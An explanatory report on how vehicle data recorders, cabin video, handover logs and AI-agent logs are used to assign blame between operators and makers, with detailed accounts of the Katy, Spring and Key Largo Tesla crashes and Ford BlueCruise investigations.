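# Recorded evidence in disputes between human operators and AI systems

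## What gets recorded, and why blame is disputed

Many automated systems work under a person's supervision. A car steers and brakes while its driver watches the road, or an AI agent (an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing files) edits a company's software while a programmer approves its steps. The operator is the person who drives with, supervises or approves the actions of such a system, and the maker is the company that builds it. After a crash or a deleted database, the operator can blame the system, and the maker can blame the operator. Courts, insurers, employers and accident investigators who have to decide between them rely on recorded evidence, such as vehicle data, video of the operator and logs of what the agent did.

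An operator's job is to watch the AI system and step in when needed, so the operator's failure is often an omission, which leaves little evidence. Disputes over ordinary accidents are mostly about something a person did, such as braking late, which leaves skid marks, or running a red light, which witnesses may have seen. When a car is driving itself, the same crash can happen whether the person supervising it never looked up or looked up and misjudged the danger. Similarly, a programmer presses the same key to approve a command whether they studied it for a minute or didn't read it.

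Control over the evidence is also unequal. The maker chooses the sensors, decides what the system stores, and often receives the data on its own servers. An injured person, or an operator facing prosecution, may have to ask an opponent for the evidence.

### Levels, overrides and takeover requests

The usual terms for who does what in an automated car come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International. It sorts driving features into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature handles both, while the driver keeps watching for hazards. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under limited conditions, with a person ready to take over on request. Level 4 removes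 the need for that person, and Level 5 also removes the limits on conditions. The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page public guide, says that up to Level 2 "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals, and that from Level 3 upward you are not, even in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, uses SAE's definition of Level 2 in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report on a fatal Tesla crash in Katy, Texas. Under that definition, Level 2 "requires the driver to be fully responsible for driving the vehicle" while the system continuously helps with both steering and speed. SAE calls this partial driving automation, though "driver assistance" is the more common phrase. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving.

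The levels are less useful in a dispute than they seem. SAE International describes them as "technical rather than legal", and it assigns roles by design rather than by what people do in practice, so a driver who stops monitoring the road still has the role of driver. A level also applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip. Anyone who wants to know who was driving at impact first has to find out which feature was on.

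Even that may not be enough, because the operator can override the system, which means taking control from it by an action such as pressing a pedal. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs lane-keeping systems that do the whole driving task on divided motorways, defines an override as driver input that takes priority "while the system is still active". One party can therefore truthfully say that the system was on, while the other truthfully says that it was not fully in control. In Katy, the NTSB reported, the driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self Driving (Supervised) and also pressed the accelerator to 100 percent.

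A takeover request passes control the other way, from system to person. The term for this is "request to intervene" in SAE's 2021 text and "transition demand" in the UN regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the September 2026 edition of the SAE document refers to an alert to perform the driving task. Under the UN regulation, the car must give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which can mean coming to a stop.

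The definition of Level 2 does not guarantee a request to take over, so the driver has to take over whenever the situation demands it. A Level 2 dispute can therefore depend on whether the driver should have noticed the need without being asked, while a Level 3 dispute can depend on whether the request came early enough. According to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a survey of liability by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a late request or an unresponsive person at Level 3 may leave both the maker and the driver open to claims, and some car companies have retreated from Level 3 for that reason.

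### The kinds of record

Most cars carry an event data recorder, a device that saves a few seconds of speed, pedal and restraint data around a crash. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not require recorders but sets a standard for companies that install them. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the 2006 standard called for five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. A 2022 study found that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvre when a car left the road or crashed at an intersection. NHTSA then raised the standard to twenty seconds at ten readings a second, but has since delayed the change. Large manufacturers must meet the new standard in a quarter of their vehicles starting in September 2028 and in all of them by September 2031.

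The event data recorder stays in the car, so whoever has the wreck generally has the data. It can show what the car and the pedals did. It may hold nothing after a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, because these recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags (Chen and Hynd, 2025, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*). US rules do not require it to show whether driver assistance was on. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, an overview of its investigations, the NTSB asks NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to record this, along with the alerts the driver received and any system faults.

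For automated driving, regulators have designed a separate device to record who had control. This control-handover recorder, which the regulations call a "Data Storage System for Automated Driving" (DSSAD), logs when the automated system was on, when it issued a takeover request and when control changed. The United Nations regulation requires it to record every activation and deactivation, with the cause (a button, the steering wheel, the accelerator, the brake), and every takeover request, with the reason. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures and any time the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input.

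Each entry carries a date and a time accurate to within one second. A car travelling at 130 km/h, the top speed the regulation allows these systems, covers 36 metres in that second. When several entries share a timestamp, the recorder must preserve their order, so an investigator can tell whether the driver braked before or after the request, but not by how many tenths of a second. New entries overwrite the oldest. A footnote mentions 2,500 timestamps, roughly six months of use, as under consideration. Investigators can read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port, subject to national law. Few cars on the road carry such a system, but *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN rules for fully automated vehicles adopted in June 2026 also call for a data storage system.

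Unlike these records, cabin video can show what the operator was doing. It comes from a camera inside the vehicle and can show where the operator's eyes and hands were, which is often the omission in dispute. Tesla's *Cabin Camera*, a page of the Model 3 manual, describes a camera above the rear-view mirror that the car uses to detect inattention and sound alerts. By default the images stay in the vehicle. If the owner has switched on data sharing, the car sends short clips to Tesla after an event such as a collision, and Tesla does not associate them with the vehicle's identification number. This protects the owner's privacy, but it presumably also makes it harder to match a clip to a crash.

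Tesla also collects a much fuller record from the car itself, the collision snapshot, which combines camera, sensor and vehicle data from the moments around a crash. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer compiles the data into one file, compresses it and sends it to Tesla, whose servers unpack the file and distribute the contents. Tesla can use these to produce an augmented video showing what the system detected and commanded. No event data recorder offers anything comparable, and the snapshot is the best available evidence on whether the system registered the hazard in time. Its weakness is custody, meaning who holds a record and controls access to it. Electrek (2025), a trade outlet working from the trial transcript, reports that after the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, the car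 uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy.

For software agents, the equivalent of a crash recording is the agent log, a time-ordered account of the agent's instructions, tool calls, approvals and results. No impact triggers it, and it can cover a whole session of work instead of a few seconds. A typical stretch might contain the programmer's request, the command the agent proposed, the programmer's approval, and the database's confirmation that the table was deleted. How long the log is kept depends on the product and on the settings of the company using it, and copies may be stored on the operator's machine, an employer's servers or the maker's servers. The log is the natural place to check which command did the damage and whether anyone approved it.

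Finally, some records come from outside the system. A phone company's records can show to the minute when a call or message occurred. Security cameras filmed the car in Katy as it went straight through an intersection where the road ended. Such records are patchy and rarely reveal anything about the software, but they usually come from someone with no stake in the outcome.

### Four questions about one crash

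People arguing over these records often treat four questions as one: who had control, who could have prevented the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, and who pays. The answers can be different parties.

Who had control is the easiest fact to record, and a handover log or a pedal trace may settle it. Who could have prevented the harm is harder to establish, because the party without control may still have had the means to prevent it. The United Nations regulation allows a lane-keeping system to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. If a car has that ability, proof that the driver pressed the accelerator does not show that the system was unable to prevent the crash. To decide whether either party could have avoided the crash, an investigator needs to know what each could perceive and how many seconds remained.

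A video may establish that a driver looked away for six seconds, but the law determines whether the driver should have been looking and what duties the maker had. According to Greenberg Traurig, an injured person may bring claims against a manufacturer for defective design, defective manufacture, or failure to warn of the system's limits. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the underlying issue as an old product liability question about how far a company must go to make its product foolproof. The NTSB has found that drivers can disengage from the driving task for extended periods and that an effective way of keeping them engaged is essential. A plaintiff can use the video and this finding to argue that the driver's lapse was foreseeable and that the maker should have designed for it. The maker can use the same video to argue that the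 driver was at fault, having accepted full responsibility by using a Level 2 system.

Liability depends on the country. In Great Britain, it may follow almost directly from who or what was driving. Chen and Hynd explain that if the handover record confirms that the automated system was driving, the company authorised to answer for that system would be legally liable, and the person in the seat would not. The United States has no federal liability statute for self-driving cars, so plaintiffs rely on state law and on general rules about negligence and defective products.

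Official investigations do not decide who is legally at fault. The NTSB describes its task in Katy as determining the probable cause so it can issue recommendations to prevent similar crashes. A probable cause explains how a crash happened, and the recommendations go to whoever can reduce the risk of another. In 2026 the board asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, NHTSA to widen data recording, and the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems. The board's request does not in itself require Ford to compensate a victim. NHTSA also investigates crashes but, as Greenberg Traurig notes, leaves it to courts and states to allocate fault.

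In many US states, a civil jury can split fault between operator and maker by percentage. Suppose a jury sets the victim's losses at $10 million and assigns 70 percent of the fault to the driver and 30 percent to the maker. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the maker owes $3 million. The jury can also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish. A maker can therefore owe a large award even when the operator admits a lapse. After the Key Largo crash, the driver admitted to being distracted, but the jury still held Tesla liable for $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

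Once fault can be divided, a record of the operator's failure no longer settles the dispute, and a missing record of the system's behaviour can change each party's share of the blame. People who accept this still disagree about what to do with the records. Some think vehicles and agents should record both the operator and the system, since a record of either alone will mislead. Others think it is more urgent to take custody of the record away from the maker, because even a complete record helps nobody if an interested party controls access to it. Still others warn against recording only the operator. Citing the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, they argue that such records document a person's lapses minute by minute but omit the decisions of the company that designed the system.

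## The case for recording both the operator and the system

Without a record, a dispute between operator and maker depends on testimony from people with unreliable memories and a stake in the outcome. A driver facing prison has a strong reason to blame the car. The maker has a product to protect, and nobody from the company was in the car. Even an honest driver who had stopped paying attention may never have formed a memory of what the car did next.

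A record of only one side can mislead. After a car crash, pedal data and video can show that the driver erred but omit that the car gave no warning, while the system's data can show that it missed an obstacle but not that the driver had ten seconds to see it. Much of the argument after such a crash is about the order of events, and reconstructing that order requires both records, timed by a common clock.

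Accident investigators have the clearest reason to hold this view, since their job is to explain a crash rather than win a case. Insurers and companies that run vehicle fleets have a more practical interest, because good evidence settles claims sooner and can clear a wrongly accused driver. Manufacturers cite the record when it helps them, as Tesla did after the crash in Katy.

### The Katy crash

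On the evening of 19 June 2026, a 44-year-old man was delivering food for DoorDash in a 2025 Tesla Model 3. The arrest affidavit, as described in KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home* (2026), cites video of him alert and walking normally as he finished what appeared to be his last delivery at about 8:02 p.m. About a minute later the car ran off a residential street, hit a kerb, left the ground and broke through the front wall of a house. It killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside.

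The driver told sheriff's deputies and paramedics that the car had been on Autopilot. He remembered driving on Highway 6 in Full Self-Driving mode, changing the music and looking at the navigation screen. He also said that he had "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account on X. In a post quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, he wrote that the driver had overridden self-driving by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash. Transport Topics noted that he offered no evidence with the post. Avila's family sued Tesla and the driver the next day.

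Investigators could check both accounts because the driver agreed to let them download the car's data. They obtained data from the airbag control module (the car's "black box"), footage from the dash and exterior cameras, and readings for steering, brake, accelerator and speed. The affidavit uses these to reconstruct the last minute. The car slowed almost to a stop under Full Self-Driving, and the driver pressed the accelerator to move it along. It then approached a left turn. Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, citing court records, reports that the system switched on the turn signal and the steering wheel began to turn left, but someone then pressed the accelerator and the wheel began to turn right. The pedal reached 100 percent within six seconds.

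Investigators found no sign that the driver had braked in the final minute. They also found no stuck pedal, floor mat interference or mechanical fault. On 1 July prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Two weeks later, in its preliminary report, the NTSB agreed with Tesla about the pedal and put the speed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

The case is strong evidence for keeping such records. Without the data, the public would have had only the driver's claim that his car drove itself into a house and the company's denial. The data also supported the driver's statement that Full Self-Driving had been engaged, although Transport Topics had understood Elluswamy to mean that it was not. Both men's accounts contained some truth, and reconciling them required records of both the pedal and the system's status.

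Tesla and the investigators agree, but their findings are not fully independent, because much of the agreement rests on readings from Tesla's own equipment. The sheriff's office said Tesla had supplied some of the data showing the override. Still, a security camera filmed the car's path, and the damage alone makes it impossible to believe that the car was driving slowly through the neighbourhood.

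### What the pedal reading leaves open

A pedal sensor measures how far the pedal has moved, not why. At least three explanations fit the 100 percent reading.

Impatience with a slow car is a weak explanation for flooring the accelerator towards a house, though the driver may have wanted to go faster. His phone held searches from May such as "tesla fsd too timid", and he had already pressed the accelerator once in the last minute to speed the car up.

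The driver may have meant to brake. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* favours this explanation, arguing that a driver who keeps a foot ready on the accelerator to nudge the car through empty intersections may press the wrong pedal in a panic. The claim that the accelerator stayed down after the impact is consistent with a driver who believed it was the brake, but also with one who was unconscious.

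Or he may have passed out, as he said. Medical tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and he denied having felt ill, but a simple faint can leave no trace that tests can detect. The steering data might count against this if investigators can show that his hands turned the wheel back from the left turn. The published accounts describe the wheel's movement but don't establish what moved it.

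The criminal charge depends heavily on which explanation is correct. The affidavit accuses the driver of causing the death recklessly, which in Texas law means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A driver who fainted, or who was trying to stop, did not do that in those six seconds, although prosecutors might still argue that he had been reckless earlier. So the best-established fact in the case does not show whether he committed the crime.

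Cabin video might show whether his eyes were open, but the downloaded records listed in KPRC's account do not include any. Tesla would not have received a copy unless he had switched on data sharing.

The record also contains little about what the system did. The family's suit alleges that Tesla's technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop. To test that claim, an expert would need to know what the car detected after the driver pressed the accelerator, whether it sounded a warning, and whether emergency braking was still available. Knowing that the driver "overrode" the system is not enough to establish this. In the Key Largo car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, pressing the accelerator overrode the speed control but left steering assistance, collision warning and automatic emergency braking in place. Its author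 is unsure whether Full Self-Driving works the same way. The family's lawyers have said they intend to obtain the collision snapshot, which may show this.

Some news coverage went further than the evidence. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) said investigators had found that a human was steering, but the NTSB's report describes an override by the accelerator and does not say who was steering. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concluded that the finding cleared Tesla's software. The NTSB had called its information preliminary, said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation, and given no probable cause.

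### The Spring crash

The driver in Katy gave an account that could be corrected using the data, but neither occupant survived a crash in Spring, another Houston suburb. On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left the road there, hit a tree and burned, killing its 59-year-old owner and a 69-year-old passenger. Nobody was behind the steering wheel when help arrived. Shepardson and Jin report in *U.S. probe finds no evidence of Tesla Autopilot use* that local police said they believed the driver's seat was empty when the car crashed, and that this claim drew wide press coverage and raised questions about Autopilot.

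But footage from the owner's home security cameras showed him getting into the driver's seat and his passenger getting into the front passenger seat, the NTSB (2021) reported that May. The car then traveled only about 550 feet before leaving the road, which left little time for anyone to change places. The car left the cameras' view before the crash, so the video could not prove who was in the driver's seat at impact.

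Investigators needed evidence from the wreck to determine whether anyone had been in the driver's seat. Fire had destroyed the car's main data storage device and damaged the module that controls the airbags and seat belts, which the NTSB sent to its recorder laboratory. In October 2021, the NTSB announced that the event data recorder and damage to the steering wheel indicated that both front seats were occupied when the car crashed (NTSB, 2021). Its final report, in February 2023, explained why the driver's seat was found empty. The driver had apparently moved to the back after hitting the airbag, according to CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash*.

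The data also countered the suspicion about Autopilot, since the NTSB found no use of it while the man owned the car. Fortune (2023) reports that the street also lacked the lane lines the system needed. The accelerator had been pressed as far as 98.8 percent and the car had reached 67 mph in a 30 mph zone, according to *Tesla Texas Crash in 2021 Caused by Model S Drunk Driver*, an article on the final report. The driver's blood alcohol was nearly double the legal limit.

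In the Spring case, recorded evidence cleared Tesla of an accusation that had started with the police, who had no obvious stake in blaming the company. But the correction took six months and depended on a home camera and a damaged module that happened to survive a fire. Investigators could check several imperfect records against each other, which is a good argument for not relying on any one device.

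### System on at the hazard, system off at impact

In both Texas cases people wanted to know whether the system was on. Even a truthful answer can mislead, because control may change hands in the last few seconds. Consider an invented crash involving a Level 3 car on a motorway:

- 18:04:10: the driver switches the automated system on.
- 18:04:31: roadworks blocking the lane come into view.
- 18:04:33: the system asks the driver to take over.
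- 18:04:37: the driver turns the steering wheel, which switches the system off.
- 18:04:38: the car hits a barrier.

The maker can truthfully say that the system was off at impact. But it was on when the hazard appeared, and the takeover request gave the driver four seconds to look up, understand the problem and steer around it. A record of only the system's status at impact would support the maker and leave out the facts behind the driver's best argument.

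A control-handover recorder would capture the switch-on, the request, the switch-off and the collision, but not necessarily the moment when the roadworks came into view. That would have to come from a camera or the system's own detection data, and without it nobody could say whether the request came promptly or late. If the timestamps were accurate only to within a second, the driver's four seconds could have been closer to three or five, which is a large difference for someone who was reading a book.

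US crash reporting rules already account for late handovers. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any point within 30 seconds of the crash, so switching the system off just before impact does not exempt a crash from reporting. The rule helps regulators find relevant cases but does not give them the sequence of events in each one.

### What the law requires

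Laws on recording differ in which systems they cover, and the gap between them is widest for driver assistance.

Event data recorders are voluntary in the United States, so carmakers have some leverage over the standard. When NHTSA extended the recording period from five seconds to twenty, the industry's trade group warned that some carmakers might disable their recorders if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA cited this risk when it delayed the change in May 2026, even though it estimated that the upgrade would cost only $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay, arguing that the change needed little more than minor software work and some extra memory.

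The longer recording would help with disputes like the one in Katy, where the accelerator took up to six seconds to reach the floor and a five-second recording might have missed the start of the press. NHTSA's research found that five seconds covered less than one percent of the duration of an intersection event, while twenty could capture up to 95 percent of the stages of crossing an intersection. Taking ten readings a second instead of two can also reveal a driver hitting the wrong pedal, which may happen between readings half a second apart. Neither version of the standard requires the recorder to show that Full Self-Driving was on.

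Germany required cars to record control handovers before UN Regulation No. 157 did. Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, passed in 2017, requires cars with highly or fully automated driving functions to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. The car's keeper must arrange for other people to receive the data if they need it to pursue or defend a claim after an accident. The data is normally kept for six months, or for three years if there has been an accident. The longer period matters because injured people often sue long after a crash, when a recorder that overwrites its oldest entries may no longer have the relevant ones.

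The Chinese government also issued a mandatory standard for data recording in automated driving systems, GB 44497-2024, in August 2024, effective January 2026. Like the German law, it covers automated driving, but most of the disputes so far have involved Level 2 cars.

The United States has no equivalent. IEEE's Vehicular Technology Society asked NHTSA to adopt an existing standard for handover recorders, calling such a device a "Scientific Witness". NHTSA declined in May 2026 because the request fell outside the scope of its rule. It added that it will have to open a separate process to consider adopting a global regulation on these recorders if the United States votes for one.

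The European Union's AI Act is broader and covers AI systems according to their use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the companies that provide these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use them. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

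The Act helps less in these disputes than its breadth suggests. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle rules, and an AI agent that edits code is not on the list of high-risk uses merely because it can delete a database. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a commentary by the developer of a tool for signing agent records, describes a hypothetical dispute that arises eighteen months after the event. A company that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have none left to produce.

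### The NTSB's complaint

The NTSB has been asking for a US standard on driver-assistance data since 2017, after it investigated a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida. Its fullest argument is in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two crashes in early 2024. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and the crashes killed three people.

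Ford had chosen to record BlueCruise data, but the data from both crashes had serious gaps. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not save the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost electrical power, but photographs and police video showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards. A separate data stream to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia, the module worked, but Ford had designed it to save only the last two seconds before a crash, in which the car travelled about 65 metres. Investigators could not establish how the car ahead had moved before it swerved around the stopped vehicles. The module recorded that the system had requested a collision warning at the last moment, but not whether the driver received it.

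Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford had to obtain a special tool from the supplier of its driver monitoring system. Without that support, the NTSB says, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Under such a voluntary system, investigators depend on what each maker decides to store and on its willingness to help. This also weakens oversight, because NHTSA cannot look for a pattern of defects in crash reports that lack the basic facts.

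Where the data did survive, it supported the case for recording both the operator and the system. In San Antonio, data on the driver's gaze helped the NTSB conclude that the car's infotainment system had distracted him. The NTSB also found a weakness in Ford's driver monitoring, which reset its distraction timer whenever a driver glanced briefly at the road. The gaze data alone would have pointed to inattention, but combined with knowledge of how the alerts worked, it also showed how the car could allow the inattention to continue.

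In Philadelphia, the car's data showed that its sensors had detected the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to request emergency braking. The driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using her phone. An investigator with evidence about only the car or only the driver could have written a convincing but incomplete account of the crash.

The NTSB is frustrated mainly with the Department of Transportation and NHTSA. In 2020, it judged their response to its 2017 recommendations unacceptable. NHTSA later planned to consider adding driver-assistance data to the recorder standard, but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union has required recorders in new car models to store the status of safety and accident-avoidance systems since July 2022, and extended the requirement to all new passenger cars by July 2024. The NTSB reasons that this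 effectively covers Level 2 data. Carmakers selling in the EU already have to record this information, which weakens any claim that doing so is impractical.

The recording rule the NTSB proposed in March 2026 would have let investigators answer the basic question in San Antonio and Philadelphia without Ford's cooperation. It would cover engagement, alerts and faults, as well as whether the system had been available and whether it had refused to activate. But this list is a minimum, and it does not expressly include what the system detected or where the driver was looking. A car could meet the minimum and still leave investigators unable to tell whether either the system or the driver had detected the hazard.

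## The case for taking the record out of the maker's hands

A recording rule like the NTSB's covers a short list of facts and would leave the fullest record of a Tesla crash, the collision snapshot, on Tesla's servers. Plaintiffs' lawyers, and the independent analysts who recover crash data for them, consider this the more urgent problem. They argue that when one party to a dispute holds the record, the other side can easily get it only if it helps the holder.

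Tesla's behaviour after two crashes gives some support for taking the record out of the maker's hands. In Katy, where the pedal data pointed to the driver, the company's head of AI published it within three days. After the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, the victims waited more than five years for the snapshot, until their own experts recovered it from the wrecked car.

Two crashes are a small sample, but the Key Largo lawsuit, Benavides v. Tesla, is worth examining in detail because a federal judge had to decide whether Tesla had hidden the data. Her order shows how a company can hold a record for years while telling a court that it doesn't have it.

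### The Key Largo crash

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides accept. Autopilot limits itself to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and the car was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection, where the car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

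McGee told the 911 operator that he hadn't been looking, and later acknowledged that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, so nobody needed a recording to show that the driver had failed. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla over the car's part in the crash. Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on a kind of road its own manual warned against, and the car had given no audible warning of the junction, the truck or the people. The plaintiffs needed the car's data to prove more than that.

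Some of that data concerned McGee's habits. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", Autopilot's penalty for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. When he crashed, he was one chime away from his second strikeout of the trip. These entries look bad for McGee, but they also show that Tesla had a record of his misuse and did little to restrict it.

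### How the snapshot went missing

The crash happened at 9:14 p.m., and the car sent its snapshot to Tesla almost at once. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, published in The Washington Post, that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, as Teslas normally do, which marked it for deletion. Unlinking a file frees the space it occupies without erasing the contents, so they survive until the computer overwrites them.

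According to the sanctions order by the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla's system normally lists an incoming snapshot under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer. It puts the unpacked files under a second ID, which identifies the trip. Employees can search for a snapshot by either ID.

Corporal David Riso, a homicide investigator with the Florida Highway Patrol, was the first person to look for the data. He asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. According to trial testimony in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), the lawyer said a letter would do, and Riso wrote "what the attorney at Tesla told me to write down". The testimony shows at least that Riso, who didn't know the snapshot existed, let the company holding it help word his request. Electrek goes further and treats the exchange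 as a trap.

In June 2019 Riso took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. One was for the media screen and the other was for Autopilot. Riso testified that the technician downloaded some data and said it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, which held the deleted snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Thadani and Siddiqui report that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Powering it on was risky because startup can trigger software updates and other automatic processes that overwrite deleted files.

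The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video in May 2023. Tesla says it found footage from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot under either ID, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told the company to produce any augmented video that existed. At a second hearing in May, Tesla said it had already handed over all its log data. It also told the plaintiffs that it couldn't examine the car's computers because the police had them.

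That August the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker who goes by greentheonly, objected that he would do exactly that if he wanted to destroy the evidence. After long negotiations he got access. In October 2024 he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the deleted data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data since before the lawsuit began.

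The recovery took a good deal of luck, because the police had kept the computers for five years and the visit to the service centre had not overwritten the file. More often, an insurer writes off the car and sells it. Mike Nelson, a lawyer whose company analyses vehicle data, told a webinar covered by Insurance Journal that he had seen parts from such cars "strewn all over North America". He advises owners to have the insurer put the wreck on hold. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access, so he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today. Tighter access may well protect owners from thieves and snoops, but it also blocks the method these plaintiffs used to learn what Tesla had.

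### Two readings of the same data

The hacker used the recovered data to make the augmented video that Tesla had said it could not produce. In the version the jury saw, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It plots a path straight through the truck.

In the plaintiffs' view, the system had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the same video showed the driver had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. He called it "an amazingly helpful piece of information" and said the company would never have thought of hiding it.

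The distances complicate both arguments. At 62 mph the car was covering about 91 feet a second, so it would have reached the truck less than two seconds after detecting it at 170 feet. Stopping from that speed takes roughly 160 to 180 feet of hard braking on a dry road, plus the distance traveled while the driver reacts. A warning at 170 feet would probably have come too late for McGee to stop, though immediate automatic braking could have made the impact much less violent.

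The plaintiffs had a better figure from the log data, which Tesla had also failed to hand over in full. They said the data showed that the car's radar detected the truck from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. But their own expert, Alan Moore, had never said conclusively that automatic emergency braking should have triggered. The two sides also disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the braking.

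Tesla's argument about McGee is sound, but it hardly depends on the snapshot, because he had already acknowledged that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or eleven seconds away at 62 mph. The recovered data added more to the case against Tesla than to the case against McGee, because only the car's own records could show what it had detected. That gives the company a possible motive for withholding them, but doesn't prove that it did.

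The records also show that Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, with a visual alert and no stated cause. Here too, its status at impact alone would have been misleading. Moore testified that the car's map data marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, yet Autopilot "did not disengage or issue a warning". This supported the plaintiffs' claim that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, a claim that doesn't depend on what happened in the last two seconds.

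### What the judge found

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of a cover-up. They said that someone at the company had tried to delete the snapshot from its servers, that Tesla had steered the police away from it, and that it had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked Judge Beth Bloom for a default judgment, which would have let them win without a trial. If she refused, they wanted her to treat the alleged defect in Autopilot as proved.

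Judge Bloom refused both in her order of 14 April 2025. She was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence", but she found a "negligent failure to timely locate and produce evidence" that Tesla had possessed since the start of the lawsuit. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

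The legal test explains much of the result. To win by default, the plaintiffs had to show wilfulness or bad faith, harm to their case, and that no lighter penalty would be enough. The judge called the burden of proving bad faith exceptionally high. She also found no significant harm to their case, since they had all the data three months before trial, although their own experts had been the ones to find it.

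Tesla later described the ruling more favourably than its wording allows. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said the court had found there was no cover-up. The judge had found only that there was too little evidence of one, and better evidence may exist.

According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the company's central database. This seems to conflict with Tesla's admission that it had the data all along. One possible explanation is that the deletion removed the index entries but left the files, which would also account for the failed searches. Even then, it would matter who deleted the entries and why. An employee clearing out old data could leave the same gap in the index as one hiding evidence, and Tesla would also own the records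 that might show which had happened.

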